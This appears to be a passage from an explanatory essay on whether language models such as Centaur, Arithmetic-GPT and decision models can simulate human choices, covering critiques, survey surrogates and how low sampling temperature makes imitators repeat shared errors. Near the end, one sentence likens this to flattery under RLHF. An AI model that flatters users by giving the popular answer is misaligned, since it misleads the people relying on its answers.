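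Using a person's history is reasonable if the aim is to forecast that person's choices. Someone who has avoided risk in 20 gambles will probably avoid it in the next. The psychologists' models couldn't learn such individual tendencies because Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to all participants. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that researchers usually fit these models to each individual, so the comparison put the models at a disadvantage. Part of Centaur's lead may therefore reflect knowledge of the individual rather than a better account of how people choose. That knowledge isn't available to a developer who wants to predict how people will react to a new product and has no history to use.

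### Removing or falsifying the instructions

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur could predict people's choices without any information about the task. They used the four tasks on which it had predicted people best. In one, participants see trees that differ in how leafy and branchy they are, and learn which kinds grow well in each of two gardens. They press one key to plant a tree and another to reject it.

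Liu and Ding made three altered versions of the transcripts. In the first, they deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, key presses and points. In the second, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time. In the third, they deleted everything except the sequence of keys the person had pressed.

| What Centaur received | Tasks on which it beat the psychologists' model |
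|---|---|
| Record of play without instructions | 4 of 4 |
| Record of play with a false instruction | 4 of 4 |
| Only the keys pressed | 2 of 4 |

Centaur did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it uses the context. Liu and Ding still conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand the instructions.

The false instruction is weaker evidence for this than it may seem. Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what participants do, and the record showed participants pressing other keys, so a good forecaster would infer that they were ignoring the instruction. The record also lists the points each decision earned, which reveals much of the task. Centaur's results on the versions that contained only key presses are harder to explain this way. With those versions, it still predicted choices on two tasks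 better than a model that psychologists had designed for the purpose.

In the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Owen Hughes reported that the Centaur researchers had not responded to his questions about these findings by the time of publication. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Hughes that Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the broader programme.

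### Choosing without a person to follow

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person for a whole session. Namazova and colleagues illustrate the difference with two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, whose payout rates swap after 50 plays. A model that always predicts that the person will repeat their last choice will be right on most plays. If the same model has to make the choices itself, it stays with one machine, even after the swap.

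When Centaur played this game with its own choices as the history, it never changed machines after the swap in some runs and switched between the two seemingly at random in others. Llama predicted choices less accurately than Centaur but adapted better when it played. The choices in this comparison came from a simple learning program, so the test doesn't directly show a departure from human behaviour.

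Their second test did use human data. In the Horizon Task, participants make four instructed plays on two slot machines and then have either one or six free choices. People pass over the machine that looks better more often when they have six choices left, because what they learn from the less familiar machine can improve later choices. Centaur's own play did not reproduce this effect, even though Psych-101 includes the task.

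Binz and colleagues had reported a more favourable result on the same task. Centaur earned an average of 54.12 points per choice and people earned 52.78. They counted these scores as equivalent because the difference was reliably below 3 points, a generous margin given that the standard deviation among people was 2.90. Centaur also sought out information about as much as people did. Two players can match on both averages and still distribute their good and bad choices differently over a game, and Namazova and colleagues examined that distribution.

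Good predictions also reveal little about how a model makes them. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave other language models a description of one planning task without training them on it. Some predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. These models are very unlikely to all be reproducing the same human thought process, and perhaps none of them is reproducing it.

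### A model trained only on arithmetic

With Llama, researchers can't tell which part of the training text makes its behaviour resemble people's. Zhu and colleagues avoided this problem by training Arithmetic-GPT, a small network with about 10 million parameters, on a million computer-generated equations such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. The training data contained no ordinary text or human choices. In the main version, numbers appeared about as often as they do in everyday life, so small sums of money were more common than large ones, and probabilities near 0 or 1 were more common than those in between.

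The researchers then froze the network and gave it each choices13k gamble as a calculation. They recorded the numbers inside the network and used logistic regression to find the combination of them that best matched the share of people choosing each gamble. The table covers the problems in which participants received no feedback.

| Basis of the prediction | Variation in people's choices explained |
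|---|---|
| Llama 3, asked to choose | 14.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT before training | 21.0% |
| Difference in expected value | 31.6% |
| Prospect theory | 51.5% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, equations without correct answers | 61.4% |
| Numbers inside Llama 3 | 66.2% |
| Arithmetic-GPT, complete equations | 70.8% |
| Network trained directly on the choices | 82.7% |

The regression was still fitted to human choices, and it had hundreds of adjustable weights, while prospect theory has only a few. This flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because the regression on the untrained network was equally flexible and explained only 21.0%. Learning correct arithmetic can't be the whole explanation either, because a network trained on equations without answers still did better than prospect theory here, although it did much worse on a smaller set of gambles. The two Llama rows also show that a model can contain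 information about people's choices that its answers don't reflect.

Inside the trained network, Zhu and colleagues found curves resembling those of prospect theory. Each extra unit of money counted for less as the amounts grew, and losses weighed about 1.4 times as much as gains, compared with about 2.25 times in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people may depart from expected value mainly because they make errors in calculating it. If so, someone who turns down a favourable bet has miscalculated and might welcome a correction. But the person may instead have calculated correctly and refused because they hate losing money, and the curves describe the refusal equally well in either case.

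### Decision models as stand-ins for people

A forecast for a whole population has to reflect the variety in people's answers, but ordinary language models often repeat the most typical one. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tests whether a new class of models, called decision models, does better. A decision model reads a question with a fixed set of options and returns a probability for each option in a single step, without generating text. Developers build these models for tasks such as sorting customer requests, not to imitate people.

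Saxena and colleagues compared ten decision models with eight language models on a US survey about household spending, five economic games and a field experiment with job applicants. In all three settings, the four leading decision models matched the spread of human answers more closely than the language models did. In the games, this held in 79 of 80 statistical comparisons, and the other showed no clear difference.

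The language models were better at giving the typical answer in the games. The score is the chance that a model's answer is more common among people than a randomly chosen person's answer. Suppose half of a population chooses option A and a quarter chooses each of B and C. A model that always answers A scores 50%, because its answer is more common whenever the person chose B or C. A second person scores only 25%. A model can therefore score higher than people by giving less varied answers than they do. Several language models beat the human score.

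Measures of spread can mislead in the opposite direction, because a decision model that cannot predict what people will do may divide its probability widely and match a varied population by luck. In the games, even assigning equal probability to every answer came fairly close to the human results. The job experiment is better evidence because it tested how the models responded to changes in pay. As the pay gap between two jobs changed, the leading decision models shifted gradually from one job to the other, as the applicants did, while the language models switched abruptly.

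Before making this comparison, the researchers removed the choices of people who seemed to be answering at random. The economists who ran the original experiment had estimated that 25 to 30% of applicants did this, based on how many chose a less flexible job that also paid $5 an hour less. Their estimate assumes that nobody could want such a job, which is plausible but can't be confirmed from the choices. The models showed almost no random answering of this kind.

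Saxena and colleagues propose training decision models on human choices as a next step. Datasets for this are growing. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101, covers about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses. Researchers using Psych-201 found that chatbot training makes models worse at imitating people, and that this effect has grown with each generation of models.

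### Whether the unpredicted part is noise

Even the best of these models leave part of human behaviour unexplained. The noisy-chooser assumption treats that part as random, but the behaviour may follow rules the models have missed. In *Random Exploration is Random*, Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for such rules in the Horizon Task, because people's first free choice is less predictable when six choices remain than when one does.

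The combined data cover 1,392 participants and 1,270,695 plays. Participants were told which machine to play in more than half of the plays, and the main analysis used only the first free choice in each game, about 169,000 choices in total. The standard model is a logistic formula that includes the difference in average payout, a bonus for the less familiar machine, a preference for left or right, and a level of noise. If flexible networks could find hidden rules in the extra variability, they should improve predictions most in the long games and so narrow the gap. The table shows how often each kind of model predicted the choice correctly, averaged over several network designs.

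| Model | One choice left | Six choices left |
|---|---|---|
| Formula, same for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, same for everyone | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Formula fitted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks told who is choosing | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Networks with information from earlier games | 78.4% | 73.0% |

Networks given the chooser's identity predicted about two points better than the formula in both kinds of game, so they hardly narrowed the gap. Information from earlier games didn't help either. The gap in the last row is smaller only because predictions for the short games got worse. A gap was already present in each person's first game, so practice can't be the only cause. Within the long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached and there was less to gain from exploring.

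The paper's title overstates its evidence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining gap does not by itself prove that the choices are random, because the networks could use only what the experiments had recorded. Unrecorded factors, such as where people were looking, whether they were fidgeting and how bored they were, might have affected their choices. The result does rule out the simplest alternative, that the standard formula was too rigid to capture a pattern in the recorded data.

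Choosing a machine at random can also be a sensible way to learn about it, especially when many plays are left. The same person therefore chooses more randomly in a long game than in a short one, and so has a lower β, because the level of noise in the formula is 1/β. People in long games value a point just as much, but they give up a few points now for the chance of more later. A developer who assumed β = 1 in both games would wrongly conclude that people in long games care less about points. A user who tries an unfamiliar style of answer out of curiosity may be making the same trade-off.

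### When an imitator beats the people it copies

Random errors that differ from person to person give an imitator a way to outperform its sources. A language model normally draws its output at random from its own forecast, and a setting called temperature adjusts the draw. At temperature T, an option with forecast probability p gets a new probability proportional to

p^(1/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model reproduces people's choice frequencies exactly. Lower temperatures make the most common choice more likely. If people are noisily rational, the model chooses an option with probability proportional to exp((β/T) × utility), so halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling everyone's β.

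The table applies this to two groups of people, assuming a perfect forecast. In the first group, half the people choose the best of three options and a quarter choose each of the others. In the second, 60% choose a long wrong answer over a short correct one.

| Temperature | Imitator picks the best of three | Imitator picks the long wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 69% |
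| 0.1 | 99.8% | 98% |
| Close to 0 | Always | Always |

In the group with three options, people's errors are split between two wrong answers, and the imitator chooses better than a typical member of the group. The best option doesn't need a majority, as long as no other option is more popular. When most people share an error, lowering the temperature makes the imitator certain to repeat it. The figures in the last column match those for flattery under RLHF, with T in place of λ, and neither method uses any information about whether the popular answer is right.

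*Transcendence*, a 2024 paper by Edwin Zhang and colleagues, demonstrated the favourable case with chess. The researchers trained networks to continue the records of online games, using only players rated below a fixed limit. At very low temperatures, the networks trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both played at a level of about 1,500. A player at that level can expect to score about 95% against an opponent rated 1,000. A network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The researchers attributed this to a lack of variety in the data, since averaging helps only when players make different mistakes.

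Natalie Abreu and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, which distinguishes three ways a model can surpass its sources. It can average out their errors, learn which source to follow on each subject, or combine facts when no single source had all of them. They studied these in an artificial world of facts with simulated experts, and again found that the variety of the sources mattered. A model that follows the right expert can correctly answer a question that most people get wrong, but the data must contain some sign of who is an expert on what.

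Playing out a chess game can show whether a popular move was good, but choices between gambles have no such test. On many choices13k problems, a majority of participants seem to have taken the gamble with the lower expected value. A model that imitated them perfectly would, at a temperature near zero, take that gamble every time. This would repeat a mistake if the participants had miscalculated, but would serve them well if they preferred a safer payment. The model's predictions would be equally accurate in both cases because, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved, even complete knowledge of what people choose does not separate what they want from the mistakes they make.
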